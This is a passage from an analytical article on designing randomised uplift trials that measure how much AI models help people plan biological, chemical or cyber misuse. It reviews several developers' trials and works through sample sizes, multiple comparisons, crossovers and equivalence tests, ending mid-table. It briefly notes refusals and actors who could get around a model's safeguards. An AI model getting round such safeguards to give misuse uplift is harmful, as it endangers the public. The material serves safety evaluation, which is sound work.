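The Mythos Preview group wrote better protocols on average than the Opus 4.6 group and significantly better ones than the internet-only group. No one produced a complete protocol. *Section 2*, a secondary summary of the card, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control and 0.68 for the agent. Neither figure appears in the card's text, so both are unconfirmed.

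Comparing the two models suggests that a biologist who already uses Opus 4.6 would produce a protocol with about 2.3 fewer critical failures, on average, with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview model as lacking the usual safeguards and doesn't describe Opus 4.6 that way. If Opus 4.6 kept its safeguards, refusals may account for part of the difference.

The card also lists results from the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, though it gives an average of 5.6 critical failures where the Opus 4.5 card gives 5.8. The Opus 4.5 participants appeared to do better than those using the newer Opus 4.6, but they had an extra day. An old result is a poor substitute for a new arm unless the participants, time allowed and scoring are the same.

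The agent averaged 4.0, close to the 4.3 for people using the same model, and its five runs ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those people. The agent also had more tools, which could have made up for the absence of a person, so the similar scores don't show that the people added nothing. Anthropic would have needed another group of people with those extra tools to separate the two effects.

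A result can also look more or less alarming depending on the threshold it is compared with. In 2025 Anthropic said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal of growing ability. In 2026 it set the threshold for notable performance at below 1.8. Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met the 2025 threshold but not the 2026 one. Neither threshold depends on how the control group did, so very able biologists could meet either one with little help from the model.

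The card's second human trial had no control group, so it provides evidence about the quality of AI-assisted plans but doesn't measure uplift. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether the plans would work. The experts rated no plan highly on both counts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, used five teams instead of individuals for the catastrophe exercise. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced LLM user. This probably represents an organised group better than ten people working alone. The description again includes no control teams, and the switch to teams makes the results hard to compare with April's.

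In a new chemistry trial that did have a control group, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet, all working independently. Anthropic reports significant uplift but gives no scores in its account of the results. With only three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could change the comparison a lot.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no uplift trial. Anthropic judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5 and relied on automated tests instead. This is a reasonable way to save participants for models that are more likely to change the assessment, but it depends on the automated tests being reliable.

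Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but it did much worse in a small experiment in the same card, where Anthropic asked each model to run a harmless 24-hour protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that short tests can miss differences in long, independent work.

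### Comparing novices with experts and with models alone

The Scale AI and SecureBio study by Zhang and colleagues used one AI condition and added two comparisons, one with human experts and one with models working alone. Neither comparison takes participants from the main trial.

Ten people without science backgrounds did the written tasks, alternating between LLM access and the internet alone. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, under a randomly assigned condition. The combined odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

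The interval is strong evidence that LLMs helped on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about novices in general, because only ten people did the written tasks. Each answered many questions, but more answers from the same people do little to show how others would perform.

Novices with LLMs did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, for instance, the novices averaged 0.413 and the experts 0.310. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which the novices averaged 0.253 and the experts 0.325.

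These comparisons show that LLMs can bring novices' written answers up to a level that specialists would respect. But the experts were a separate group with a tight time limit, so the comparisons don't show that novices with LLMs are generally as capable as experts. Experts with LLMs might also have scored much higher than either group. To measure that, the researchers would have had to randomly assign experts to work with or without LLMs.

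Models often did better alone than novices did with them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model scored 0.605 by itself, while novices using LLMs averaged 0.422. This suggests that the models had useful abilities that people weren't getting from them. That matters for a release decision, because better user training or a simpler interface might increase uplift even if the models didn't change.

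The gap between the models alone and the novices is probably smaller than it looks. Picking the best model after seeing every model's score favors the models, since a novice wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. On the human pathogen test, the average model scored 0.411 alone, and the novices scored 0.413.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, novices with LLMs averaged 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions. But some participants had found this test's questions online, so leaked answers could have raised the novices' average.

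Model-alone scores are weaker evidence than randomised arms because researchers choose the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and how to handle refusals. In the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, which is sensible for the model as released but too low for an actor who could get around its safeguards. Repeated runs can measure a model's consistency but not how much its help would vary between people.

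### What more AI arms don't separate

Extra AI arms can show whether people do better with one model than another, but they can't separate the effect of information from the effect of AI help. RAND's study had three access conditions but no closed-book cells, so it didn't measure the value of the web itself.

This gap is especially noticeable in the black cell. Mouton and colleagues attribute its high biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to the LLM. A similar team with the same papers and no LLM could have tested this explanation, but adding a third model would not have helped.

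Testing more models also doesn't show how uplift depends on the actor's resources. Opus 4 gave uplift of 2.53 times in Anthropic's planning trial with novices and 1.82 times in its virology trial with biologists. The two trials had different tasks and scoring, so these figures don't show that novices gain more from AI. Both trials used an internet-only control, so neither measured what Opus 4 would add for a working biologist who already has journals and colleagues.

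Anthropic came closer to comparing actors when it ran a defensive crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5. Three teams paired an LLM expert with a plant-disease specialist, and three paired an LLM expert with a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams outscored every specialist team. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

That conclusion holds only if specialists would have outperformed generalists without AI, which the exercise didn't test. Even if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but there was no control group to test that estimate. To find out whether the model closed a gap between specialists and generalists, Anthropic would have needed teams of both kinds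 working without it.

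## Working out what each extra arm costs

A team with 60 volunteers can put 30 in each of two arms or 15 in each of four. Using four arms lets the team answer more questions, but each average comes from half as many people, so chance affects every comparison more. The team can calculate the size of this increase before recruiting anyone.

Suppose the team splits *N* participants equally over *m* arms, so that each arm has *N*/*m* people. Scores differ from person to person even within an arm, and the standard deviation, σ, measures that spread. The average of one arm has a variance of σ² divided by the number of people in it, which is *m*σ²/*N*. A contrast subtracts one average from another and picks up the random error of both, so its variance is twice as large:

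variance of a contrast = 2*m*σ²/*N*

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. With 60 people, it is 0.26 standard deviations for two arms, 0.32 for three and 0.37 for four.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time, which means it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. A true effect of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so the smallest detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors.

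The table below shows the results for 60 people, in standard deviations. It also shows the effect of a Bonferroni correction, which guards against false positives by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

| Arms | People per arm | Smallest detectable effect | With a Bonferroni correction | Total people needed to keep 0.72 with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.72 (one comparison) | 60 |
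| 3 | 20 | 0.89 | 0.98 (two comparisons) | 109 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.02 | 1.18 (three comparisons) | 160 |

The true figures are slightly worse, because a small trial also has to estimate σ from its own data.

In the earlier six-arm example, AI added 15 points for people who could search the web. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-arm trial with 60 people has about an 83% chance of detecting that gain. Splitting the same 60 people across four arms lowers the chance to 54%, and applying the correction lowers it further to 37%.

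Some contrasts cost far more than others, because the number of people needed rises with the inverse square of the effect. Halving the effect quadruples the sample. For the same example, with 80% power and no correction:

| Contrast | True difference | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Open web against memory | 25 points | 10 |
| AI for someone with the web | 15 points | 28 |
| AI for someone with the web and specialist literature | 11 points | 52 |
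| Specialist literature for someone with the web | 5 points | 251 |

A small closed-book arm can therefore be enough. Measuring what paid journals add might take 500 people, which is more than most teams will recruit. Interactions also need large samples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the sample for an interaction at about four times that for a main effect.

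Medical statisticians often describe multi-arm trials as efficient. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, point out that a three-arm trial needs 25% fewer people than two separate trials. With 30 people per arm, that is 90 instead of 120, because both comparisons use the same control. This helps a team that would otherwise have run both trials, but a team with only 60 people would have to make each group smaller to add a third. Juszczak, Altman and colleagues, in *Reporting of multi-arm parallel group randomized trials*, the 2019 extension of medicine's CONSORT reporting rules, warn that when participants are limited, extra groups can "further dilute already insufficient power".

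### Making the shared arm larger

When several contrasts share an arm, making that arm larger than the others uses a fixed number of people slightly better than making all the arms equal. An extra person in the shared arm improves all of those contrasts, while an extra person elsewhere improves only one.

Suppose *k* arms of equal size are each compared with one shared arm that is *c* times as large. For a fixed total sample size, the variance of each comparison is proportional to (1 + 1/*c*)(*k* + *c*), which equals *k* + 1 + *c* + *k*/*c*. Only the last two terms depend on *c*, and their sum is smallest when *c* is the square root of *k*. *Platform Trials* (2023) credits this rule to a 1955 paper by the statistician Charles Dunnett, although *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) derives a general formula and notes that Dunnett did not give one.

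In a trial with closed-book, internet-only and internet plus AI arms, the internet-only arm is shared, because each of the other two is compared with it. It should be about 1.4 times as large as each of the others, the ratio that *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives for two treatments and one control. A team with 60 participants would put 24 in the internet-only arm and 18 in each of the other two.

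Assigning more participants to the control than to each other arm helps only slightly. The smallest detectable effect falls from 0.89 to 0.87 standard deviations. With three arms around one control, a split of 21, 13, 13 and 13 reduces it from 1.02 to 0.99. Of the 59 medical trials in *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, 83% used equal allocation.

A team can detect a smaller effect in the contrast it cares about most by assigning more people to the two arms being compared. If it puts 25 people in the internet arm, 25 in the AI arm and only 10 in the closed-book arm, the smallest detectable effect of AI falls to 0.79 standard deviations. The smallest detectable effect of the web rises to 1.05, or 21 points in the example, still below the web's true effect of 25 points. This split depends on a guess that the web makes a large difference. If the guess is wrong, the closed-book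 arm will be too small to tell the team much.

*Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* notes that the square-root rule also assumes scores are equally spread in every arm. On a hard task, people working from memory may all score close to zero. Their average is then fairly precise even with few people, which is another reason to keep that arm small.

### Whether to correct for several comparisons

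If an AI system has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Three independent tests have about a 14% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction brings this back to 5% or less by lowering the threshold for each of the three comparisons to 1.67%.

Dunnett's test also corrects for multiple comparisons, and it needs slightly fewer people than Bonferroni when the comparisons share a control. If the control arm contains weak volunteers, every treatment looks better than it is. False positives therefore tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is below 14%. In a large trial with three comparisons, Dunnett's test requires a difference of about 2.35 standard errors, compared with about 2.39 for Bonferroni, which reduces the 160 people in the first table to 156. Dunnett's test doesn't help with two matched pairs that have different controls,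 such as AI with the web and AI with the literature, because those contrasts have no arm in common.

Testing comparisons in a fixed order avoids the need for stricter thresholds. The team ranks its comparisons before the trial and tests the first at the 5% level. If the result is significant, the team tests the next at 5%, and continues until a result is not significant. Any remaining comparisons are only exploratory.

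A misuse trial should rank the AI contrast first. Suppose the averages are 20 from memory, 21 with the web and 50 with both the web and AI. If the team starts by comparing the web against memory, that comparison fails, and the team has to stop before it tests the 29-point gain from AI.

Statisticians disagree about when a correction is necessary. According to Molloy and colleagues, many agree with US and European regulators that a trial meant to confirm a result should include a correction when its arms are different doses of one drug. They disagree about trials of distinct treatments that share a control. The *New England Journal of Medicine* requires a correction there too, even for exploratory analyses. Molloy and colleagues think it shouldn't be required. They argue that publishing several unrelated trials in one journal issue also raises the chance of a false positive somewhere in the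 issue, and nobody proposes a correction for that. In their view, the need for a correction depends on whether the tests support one claim or several. If a company could say that its drug works when any one dose does, the correction should cover all the doses.

Practice is just as divided. Lee, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, reviewed 97 trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research. Only 35% allowed for multiple comparisons when setting their sample size. Of the 90 that reported a full analysis, 37% corrected for multiple comparisons and 38% didn't mention them. Of the 25 that had based their sample size on a Bonferroni correction, only ten used it in the analysis. The distinction between related and distinct treatments is also hard to apply. The reviewers agreed that the treatments were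 distinct in nine trials, and were unsure or disagreed about another 37.

By the reasoning of Molloy and colleagues, the effect of the web and the effect of AI are separate questions, so testing both needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Two versions of a company's model are more like two doses of a drug if the company would announce uplift when either version showed it, so they would need one.

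But a correction that reduces false alarms also makes the trial miss more real effects, and in a misuse trial a missed effect may be the worse error. In the four-arm example, the correction cuts the chance of detecting a 15-point gain from 54% to 37%. Only measured gains above about 17.5 points would then count as significant, so every significant estimate would exaggerate the true 15-point gain. For the comparison that bears on safety, it seems better to leave the threshold at 5% and tell readers how many other comparisons the team made.

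To claim that none of several models gives dangerous uplift, a company has to show it for each model separately. It doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a single failure defeats the claim. But requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If each of two tests has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that both do could be as low as 64%.

### Naming the deciding comparison in advance

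Juszczak and colleagues recommend that researchers include every arm in at least one planned comparison, identify the primary comparisons beforehand, and explain the sample size for each. A team that can't say which comparison an arm is for should drop the arm.

With six arms and 15 pairs, the chance that at least one pair will differ significantly is more than one in three, even if no resource has any effect. Medical journal editors mostly worry about researchers who pick out such a pair and announce a discovery. A company that hopes to release a model has the opposite temptation, and could emphasise a comparison for which the trial was too small to detect a difference. Readers could not tell from the published result whether the company chose that comparison before or after seeing the scores.

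Where a safety threshold depends on the trial, the team should therefore write down which two arms it will compare to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, which score it will use and how large a difference would cross the threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends specifying a single primary outcome, the smallest detectable effect and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers automated tests rather than uplift trials, but its rule that a company should disclose what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it committed to that in advance, fits here too. The standard gives the example of an imaginary developer that told British and American government institutes, before any testing, that novice uplift of 30 percentage points would count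 towards a higher risk rating.

The smallest difference the trial is designed to detect also determines how many people it needs. Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 40% takes about 29 people per arm, and detecting a rise of only 10 percentage points would take far more.

### When few people succeed

Many laboratory trials record only whether each person succeeds. The variance of such an outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and for 80% power at the 5% level the number needed in each arm is approximately:

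7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If 5% of people succeed with the web alone and 15% succeed with the web and AI, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137 people per arm. Even though AI triples the success rate in this example, a two-arm trial needs about 275 people to detect the difference reliably. A four-arm trial needs about 550, or over 730 with a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. To detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, each arm needs about 430 people.

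The main laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, with groups of 76 and 77 people, would have had a little over a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%. A medical trial that Juszczak and colleagues cite shows how large a trial may need to be when outcomes are uncommon. It compared two new types of catheter with a standard one. Its planners expected a bad outcome in 11% of the control group and wanted to detect a fall of 3.3 percentage points. For 90% power, allowing for two comparisons and for dropouts, they needed 7,035 patients.

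No uplift trial in a laboratory will recruit thousands of people, so scoring smaller steps is usually better, as Hong and colleagues did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a report on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Someone who ruins the first day's work can still provide evidence about the second and third days. Such a trial no longer measures whether a novice could complete the whole task without being rescued after a failure, so the team should record that separately.

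### Time, laboratory space and grading

The cost of an extra arm includes more than its participants' time. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an additional arm of 77 people attending all 39 sessions would have meant about 12,000 more hours of laboratory work. Even a short trial with specialists is expensive. In one of their sample passages, McCaslin and colleagues use a rate of $200 an hour for experts. At that rate, ten biologists working for 16 hours each would cost $32,000, excluding the cost of grading their plans.

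A trial may run out of laboratory space before it runs out of money. McCaslin and colleagues warn that when participants share equipment, one person can contaminate a workspace and spoil the next person's samples. Adding arms increases this risk unless the team rents more space or runs the trial in batches. Each batch should include people from every arm. Otherwise, a difference between arms could be due to a faulty incubator in March or a new version of the AI system in April.

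The trials also need observers, and the Los Alamos team would ideally use several who take notes independently. The team estimates that designing a task, obtaining ethical approval, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. An extra arm adds little design work but a good deal of observation.

Teams can reduce the number of participants they need by paying for more reliable grading. Inconsistent graders add random error to every score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum reliability of about 0.70, on a scale where 1 means that none of the differences between scores come from grading error. At 0.70, a trial needs 1.43 times as many people as it would with perfect grading. Averaging the scores of two such graders raises the reliability to about 0.82 and cuts the multiple to 1.21. With two graders,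 60 participants provide as much information as about 71 with one. A second grader is probably cheaper than 11 more biologists, though the saving is smaller when the graders are scarce experts who need security clearance.

### Rich description or stricter tests

In the Los Alamos pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet arm and three in the AI arm finished. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would still have at least three of those four successes about 26% of the time by chance.

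Participants who failed could try again after brief guidance from an expert. The report's text is inconsistent about how many then succeeded, but its results table shows that three people in the internet arm and four in the AI arm had finished by the end. A laboratory test confirmed the intended product for two of the three in the internet arm and three of the four in the AI arm. The gap between the arms had shrunk to one person, and some of the help had come from a human expert.

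The Los Alamos team concluded that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It would rather record what people do at each step, including their mistakes, and give these observations as much weight as the scores. Some of what it saw supports this approach. While preparing the study, the team noticed that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the final study, participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. A completion rate would show neither problem, and both suggest ways a developer might limit or improve the help a model gives.

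*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims that AI causes some effect. It argues that early results set precedents in a young field, where researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data. At 80% power, the stricter level requires about 1.7 times as many participants, so the two-arm trial of 60 would need 102. The paper also advises teams with no better estimate to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Together, these recommendations imply 166 to 296 people per arm. Four arms would need about 670 to 1,180 people, while the median uplift study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110.

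The two positions overlap. The guidelines also call for interviews, screen recordings and chat logs, and treat a P value as a matter of degree, so that a result of 0.03 is weak evidence rather than no evidence. The Los Alamos team accepts that larger studies are better, other things being equal. They mainly disagree about what uplift trials are for. The Los Alamos report describes a world in which regulators and developers don't need a single yes-or-no answer. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's use of a planning trial in 2025 to help decide which models needed stricter safeguards. When a decision depends on the size of an effect, somebody has to estimate it, and observations such as the notes about red buttons can't replace that estimate.

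Variation between people is also a weak argument against statistics. It makes effects harder to detect, but it is just as much of a problem for an observer who generalises from watching five people. The report's rule for sample size is weak too, because it conflates an attacker's willingness to continue with the chance of success. The report suggests making the AI arm about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means 100 people, which the report considers enough to catch uplift that succeeds about 1% of the time. Even if both probabilities were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of containing at least one success.

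The 0.005 level was designed to stop researchers from announcing effects that aren't there, but in a misuse trial it makes a real effect too easy to miss. With 60 people in two arms, it lowers the chance of detecting an effect of 0.72 standard deviations from 80% to 50%. That trade-off is sensible for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive, but not for a warning that a model helps people plan attacks. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. A small team would do well to take their advice on planning and openness, observe its participants as closely as Los Alamos did, and leave the 0.005 level to studies where a false alarm is the main danger.

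### Why "no significant uplift" doesn't show safety

Suppose 15 people with web access average 45 points and 15 people with web access and AI average 52, again with a standard deviation of 20. The difference isn't significant, so a company could truthfully report "no significant uplift", even though the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 21 points. The result is consistent with AI lowering scores slightly or raising them by nearly half.

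Smaller arms are even less informative. With 12 people using AI and six in the control arm, as in one of Anthropic's comparisons from April 2026, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. When successes are rare, an arm can easily produce none. If none of ten participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

A company that wants to show that uplift is small needs a different test, in which it decides in advance on the largest uplift it would tolerate and then shows that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Researchers call this an equivalence test when they set limits in both directions, and the 2026 guidelines suggest considering one when the expected effect is zero or small. With a limit of 10 points and a standard deviation of 20, the company needs about 63 people per arm for an 80% chance of success if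 the AI has no effect at all, and about 251 if the AI really adds 5 points. Both figures are higher than the 28 per arm needed to detect a 15-point gain.

McCaslin and colleagues' preliminary advice for teams that can't recruit that many is that small studies can still be useful, but reports should make clear what a study did and did not have the power to show. For the 30-person comparison above, the company would state that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 20 points, that it could easily have missed a gain of 10, and that the data don't rule out a gain of 21. If the company's safety threshold is 15 points, the trial hasn't shown that the model is below it.

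## Choosing a design for a fixed number of participants

Most teams start with a fixed number of volunteers and must decide how to divide them. Suppose a team has 120, a little more than the median of 110 in the studies that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues. The table shows the smallest effect that each of four designs can detect with 80% power at a 5% significance level, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The last column assumes, as in the earlier examples, that individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

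| Design | Number of people | What it estimates | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms | 60 with the web, 60 with the web and AI | AI help for someone who can search | 0.51 | 10 |
| Three arms | 20 closed-book, 50 with the web, 50 with the web and AI | AI help for someone who can search | 0.56 | 11 |
| | | What the web adds to memory | 0.74 | 15 |
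| Two-by-two factorial | 30 in each combination of web (yes or no) and AI (yes or no) | Average effect of AI | 0.51 | 10 |
| | | Effect of AI at one level of web access | 0.72 | 14 |
| | | Interaction between AI and the web | 1.02 | 20 |
| Crossover | All 120 work both with and without AI | AI help for someone who can search | 0.23 | 5 |

Each figure is 2.80 times the standard error of the difference between two arms. For arms of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, that standard error is √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) standard deviations. Two arms of 60 have a standard error of 0.183, which gives 2.80 × 0.183 = 0.51. Two arms of 50 have a standard error of 0.20, which gives 0.56. An arm of 20 and an arm of 50 have a standard error of 0.265, which gives 0.74.

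Moving 20 people into a closed-book arm only slightly reduces the chance of detecting a gain from AI. If AI adds 15 points for people who can search, that chance falls from 98% with two arms to 96% with three. The three-arm trial is also almost certain to detect the 25 points that the web adds in the running example, so it can show that help raises scores on the task. For a team with 120 people and one actor to model, this is probably the best trade-off among the designs that test each person once.

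### When a factorial design pays

The factorial trial estimates the average effect of AI by comparing all 60 people who have AI with all 60 who don't, which again gives 0.51. The same 120 people also provide an equally precise estimate of the average effect of the web. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of this idea in British medicine to Richard Peto, who wrote in 1978 that such a trial could provide "two independent answers for the price of one".

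The advantage of pooling the arms with and without web access depends on AI adding the same amount in both, and in the running example it doesn't. To find out what AI adds for someone who can search, the team has to compare only the two 30-person arms with web access. That comparison uses half the participants, so its standard error is √2 times as large and the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.72 standard deviations. The chance of detecting the 15-point gain drops to 83%.

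The interaction is the difference between two such effects. Its estimate combines the random error of four arms of 30, so the standard error is √(4/30), or 0.365, and the smallest detectable interaction is 1.02. This is double the smallest detectable average effect of AI, so detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size.

Some statisticians nevertheless describe interactions and average effects as equally precise. Walwyn and colleagues show that this comes from a different definition of the interaction. In 1935 Frank Yates defined it as half the difference between the two effects. In the example, his definition halves both the interaction, from −20 points to −10, and its standard error, so the trial has the same 78% chance of detecting it under either definition. But a team that takes a sample-size formula from one textbook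 and an expected effect from another could recruit only a quarter of the people it needs if the textbooks define the interaction differently.

A factorial design suits a misuse trial better if it crosses AI with specialist literature and gives everyone the web, because all four arms then resemble plausible actors. In the running example, AI adds 15 points for people without the literature and 11 for people with it, so the average of 13 is within two points of both. Using all 120 people, the team can detect an average effect of about 10 points. Ronald Fisher argued that a conclusion has a wider basis when researchers vary the surrounding conditions instead of holding them constant. Here, the average would cover actors with and without the literature.

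But the team has to assume that the two effects are similar, because a trial with 120 people has less than a 10% chance of detecting the real difference of 4 points. If AI added 24 points for people without the literature and 2 for people with it, the average would still be 13, which would badly understate the danger from actors without the literature. The team should therefore publish each effect separately, with its wider confidence interval, alongside the average.

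### Crossovers and the order of conditions

A crossover is precise because it compares each person's two scores, which cancels out stable differences in ability. If the correlation between those scores is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ². With a correlation of 0.6 and 120 people, the standard error is √(0.8/120), or 0.082 standard deviations, and the smallest detectable effect is 0.23. A crossover with 24 people would have the same smallest detectable effect as the two-arm trial, 0.51, but each person would have to attend twice.

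The weakness of a crossover design is that participants can't unlearn what they learned in an earlier session. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the patient's body before giving the second. Studies of AI assistance have copied this "washout" interval, with a week between sessions in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) and 15 minutes in *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025). A break lets people rest, but someone who learned a useful method from a chatbot will probably still remember it a week later.

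Researchers can reduce the problem by setting a different task in each session and having half the participants start with AI. If one task is harder than the other, they should also vary which task comes first. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) did both, randomly assigning programmers to four sequences so that each condition appeared equally often in each session and with each task.

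Reversing the order cancels practice effects only if they are the same size in both orders. Suppose people average 45 points with the web and 60 with the web and AI, and two equal groups complete the two conditions in opposite orders. People who start with the web alone learn enough to add 4 points to their second score, while those who start with AI learn enough to add 10.

| Order | First session | Second session | Apparent gain from AI |
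|---|---|---|---|
| Web, then web plus AI | 45 | 60 + 4 = 64 | 19 |
| Web plus AI, then web | 60 | 45 + 10 = 55 | 5 |

The average apparent gain is 12 points, but the true gain is 15. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in general, the combined estimate equals the true effect plus half the carryover gap. The gap is the carryover from starting without AI minus the carryover from starting with it, here 4 − 10 = −6 points, so the estimate is 3 points too low. An AI system that teaches well would produce this pattern, so a crossover would make it look less dangerous than it is.

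Many researchers test for a gap and combine the two sessions if they don't find one. Liu and Zhang show that this test is generally weaker than an ordinary test of the treatment effect using only the first session. With 120 people and a correlation of 0.6, it reliably detects only gaps of at least about 0.91 standard deviations (18 points), and it has about a 15% chance of detecting the 6-point gap above. Liu and Zhang also took a survey experiment with 453 people and artificially lowered one group's second answers by 0.20 points on a three-point scale. The test still found no gap, even though the change shifted the combined estimate by more than a third of the original effect.

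They recommend arguing from the subject matter that the gap should be small, then calculating how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the example, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-point estimate runs from about 9 to 15. It would take a gap of about 18 points in the opposite direction to explain away the whole benefit. In a misuse trial, researchers should also do the calculation for the upper end of the interval. If a company would tolerate uplift of up to 20 points, the result looks safe, but a gap of −10 points would be enough to put 20 within the range of plausible values.

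Liu and Zhang still favour designs that test people twice, and find that many published conclusions hold under plausible gaps. Those conclusions come from social science, where the first condition may be only a differently worded question. Participants have far more opportunity to learn from two days of work with an AI system.

If a team randomly assigns the order of the conditions, the first session is still a valid two-arm trial whatever happens later. With 120 people, the first session alone can detect an effect as small as 0.51 standard deviations. The team should report the first-session estimate next to the combined estimate, and should be wary if the two differ a lot.

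### Meta's fixed order

Meta's hacking study with 62 of its employees lacked this protection. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that everyone spent an hour on one challenge with only search engines, then an hour on another with Llama 3 405B. The researchers measured how many phases of each simulated attack people completed and how long they took.

Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and took under two minutes less per phase. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, and Meta concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

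Because no participant used the model first, the difference between the stages combines the effect of the model, anything people learned in the first hour, and any difference in difficulty between the challenges. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reused techniques from the first stage, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. They also mention influences that could have hidden a benefit, such as volunteers rushing the second stage because it ran into their scheduled meetings, or waiting for the model to finish long answers. Nobody knows which influences were stronger, so the 22% could be too high or too low.

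If half of each group had started with the model, the study would have needed no extra volunteers, and the first hour would have provided a small two-arm comparison. The fixed order rules out that comparison because everyone was in the same condition during that hour.

### Why crossovers appeal for experts

One proposal in biosecurity would use crossovers mainly for experts, giving them a different but equally difficult task in each session and reversing the order for half of them. A recent doctoral graduate and the head of a large laboratory may both count as experts but perform very differently. Advocates argue that a crossover avoids this problem by using each expert as their own control.

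Random assignment prevents these differences between participants from favouring one arm on average, but they still add noise, which is worst in the small trials that teams can usually run with experts. Two arms of 12 experts can detect an effect as small as 1.14 standard deviations, while a crossover with the same 24 people can detect one as small as 0.51. Experts also start with more knowledge of the field, so they probably learn less in the first session than novices would.

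The gain from a crossover depends on experts who do well on one task also doing well on the other. This might not always happen. For example, a virologist might beat a biochemist on the first task and lose on the second. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the crossover would detect an effect of 0.72 standard deviations, which is still much smaller than what two separate arms could detect. The case for a crossover seems strong for trials with a few dozen specialists, if the team can write two comparable tasks and tests them on other experts first.

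### The Amazon and Nemesys study

Gupta and colleagues combined separate groups with a repeated measurement. Their study of an unreleased Amazon model, whose participants had limited training and followed a written attacker profile, divided people in each of four domains into three groups:

- Group A wrote a plan on the first day without the model, then revised it on the second day with the model.
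- Group B wrote a plan on the first day without the model and didn't return.
- Group C wrote a plan on the first day with the model and didn't return.

The first day lasted six hours and the second four. The team tried to balance the groups on previous experience with LLMs. Before grading, staff removed remarks that revealed the use of a model. At least two technical and two operational experts then scored each plan without knowing which group had written it.

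| Domain | Group A | Group B | Group C | Material uplift | Model-assisted work rated expert-level |
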